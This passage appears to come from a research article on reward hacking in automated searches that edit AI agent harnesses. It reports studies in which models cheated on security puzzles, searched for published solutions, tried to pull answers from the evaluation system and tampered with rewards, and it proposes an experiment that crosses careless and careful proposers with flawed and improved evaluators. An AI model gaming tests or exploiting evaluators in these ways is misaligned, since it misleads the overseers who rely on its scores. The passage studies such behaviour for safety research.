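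An outer loop edits the agent harness, so these results bear on whether selection could produce a general tendency to cheat. Phan and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on simple kinds of gaming led it to tamper with its reward. An outer loop doesn't change the model's weights, but Muse Spark's results suggest that it could still change behaviour a lot. The AIDE² result suggests that the change can also be for the better. Whether behaviour improves or worsens would depend partly on what the evaluator counts as success.

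The clearest illustration comes from Kouremetis and colleagues, who gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three prompt conditions: no instruction about cheating, a standard instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The first column below includes failed attempts to cheat. The pass rates for the two conditions with instructions are calculated from the published totals.

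| Instruction | Runs with cheating | All passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

A search that counted every pass would drop the severe warning, because agents without any instruction passed about 5 points more often. A search that counted only honest passes would keep the warning, because it raised the honest pass rate by about 8 points. The standard instruction is better than none on both measures, but its advantage is only 0.7 points when every pass counts, so a search using that measure might easily drop it by chance. Only the evaluator differs between the two searches. As with the ImpossibleBench instructions, a search that can edit a model's prompts can also change how well the model behaves, so the model's good behaviour is not a dependable safeguard.

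Instructions also have limits. Eight of the 22 models still had passes that involved cheating after the severe warning. The number of runs with searches for published solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number with attempts to get answers from the evaluation system itself rose from 15 to 20. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate fell from 65.2% of runs to zero, while Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4% throughout. Each combination of model, puzzle and prompt ran only once, so Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four puzzles or fewer for a single model. Phan and colleagues also found that reminders usually reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when the prompt told it to do its own work.

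Another reason to focus on the evaluator is that a better evaluation can address all four kinds of error in a score, while a better model reduces only some of them. Giving the proposer a better disposition would reduce deliberate gaming and tampering, but even a perfectly honest proposer can cause both by accident. Selection luck and overfitting don't depend on anyone's honesty.

### Crossing the evaluator with the proposer

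These studies measure how models behave on tasks, but not how often a model acting as proposer writes an edit that exploits the evaluator, or how often a search keeps such an edit. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer, Kunvar Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark. The exploit rate ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, and making the environment harder to exploit reduced exploits by 87.7%. The experiment had no outer search loop, however, so it did not measure how often a search proposes or keeps such edits.

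A direct test would run the same search with two proposers and two evaluators. One proposer would be a model that often cheats, and the other a model that rarely does. One evaluator would contain known flaws, and the other would be the same evaluator with most of those flaws fixed. The task-solving model would stay the same, because otherwise its cheating could be mistaken for the proposer's. After each search, the researchers would compare the winning agent's score with its score on a trusted measure that the search had never used.

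If the proposer's disposition matters more, the careful proposer should keep the gap between the two measures small even with the flawed evaluator. If the evaluator matters more, the gap should appear with both proposers and grow with the length of the search. The two effects may well multiply, since an exploit needs both a flaw in the evaluator and an edit that uses it. Suppose the careless proposer exploits the flawed evaluator in 5% of cycles, and that the careful proposer and the improved evaluator each cut this rate by a factor of ten. The chance of at least one exploit in 80 cycles is then as follows.

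| | Flawed evaluator | Improved evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Careless proposer | 98% | 33% |
| Careful proposer | 33% | 4% |

In this example, it makes no sense to ask which of the two is the weak point, because improving either one helps equally. Running the search for 800 cycles would raise the 4% back to 33%.

The experiment should also include searches that keep edits regardless of score, as SelfSearch does. If exploits are as common in those searches as in searches that select on the score, the proposer causes them. If exploits are more common with selection, the difference measures how many more selection produces.

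The main obstacle is the number of repeats needed. Srikanth and colleagues compared two proposer agents, running three searches with each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the searches varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive. Twenty repeats of each of the four combinations, or 80 searches, would cost about $1.8 million at the price of a full Darwin Gödel Machine run. They would cost about $800 before final testing at about $10 each, roughly the cost of the small score-guided searches in the SelfSearch comparison. Those searches made only ten revisions, so the planted flaws would have to be fairly easy to find.
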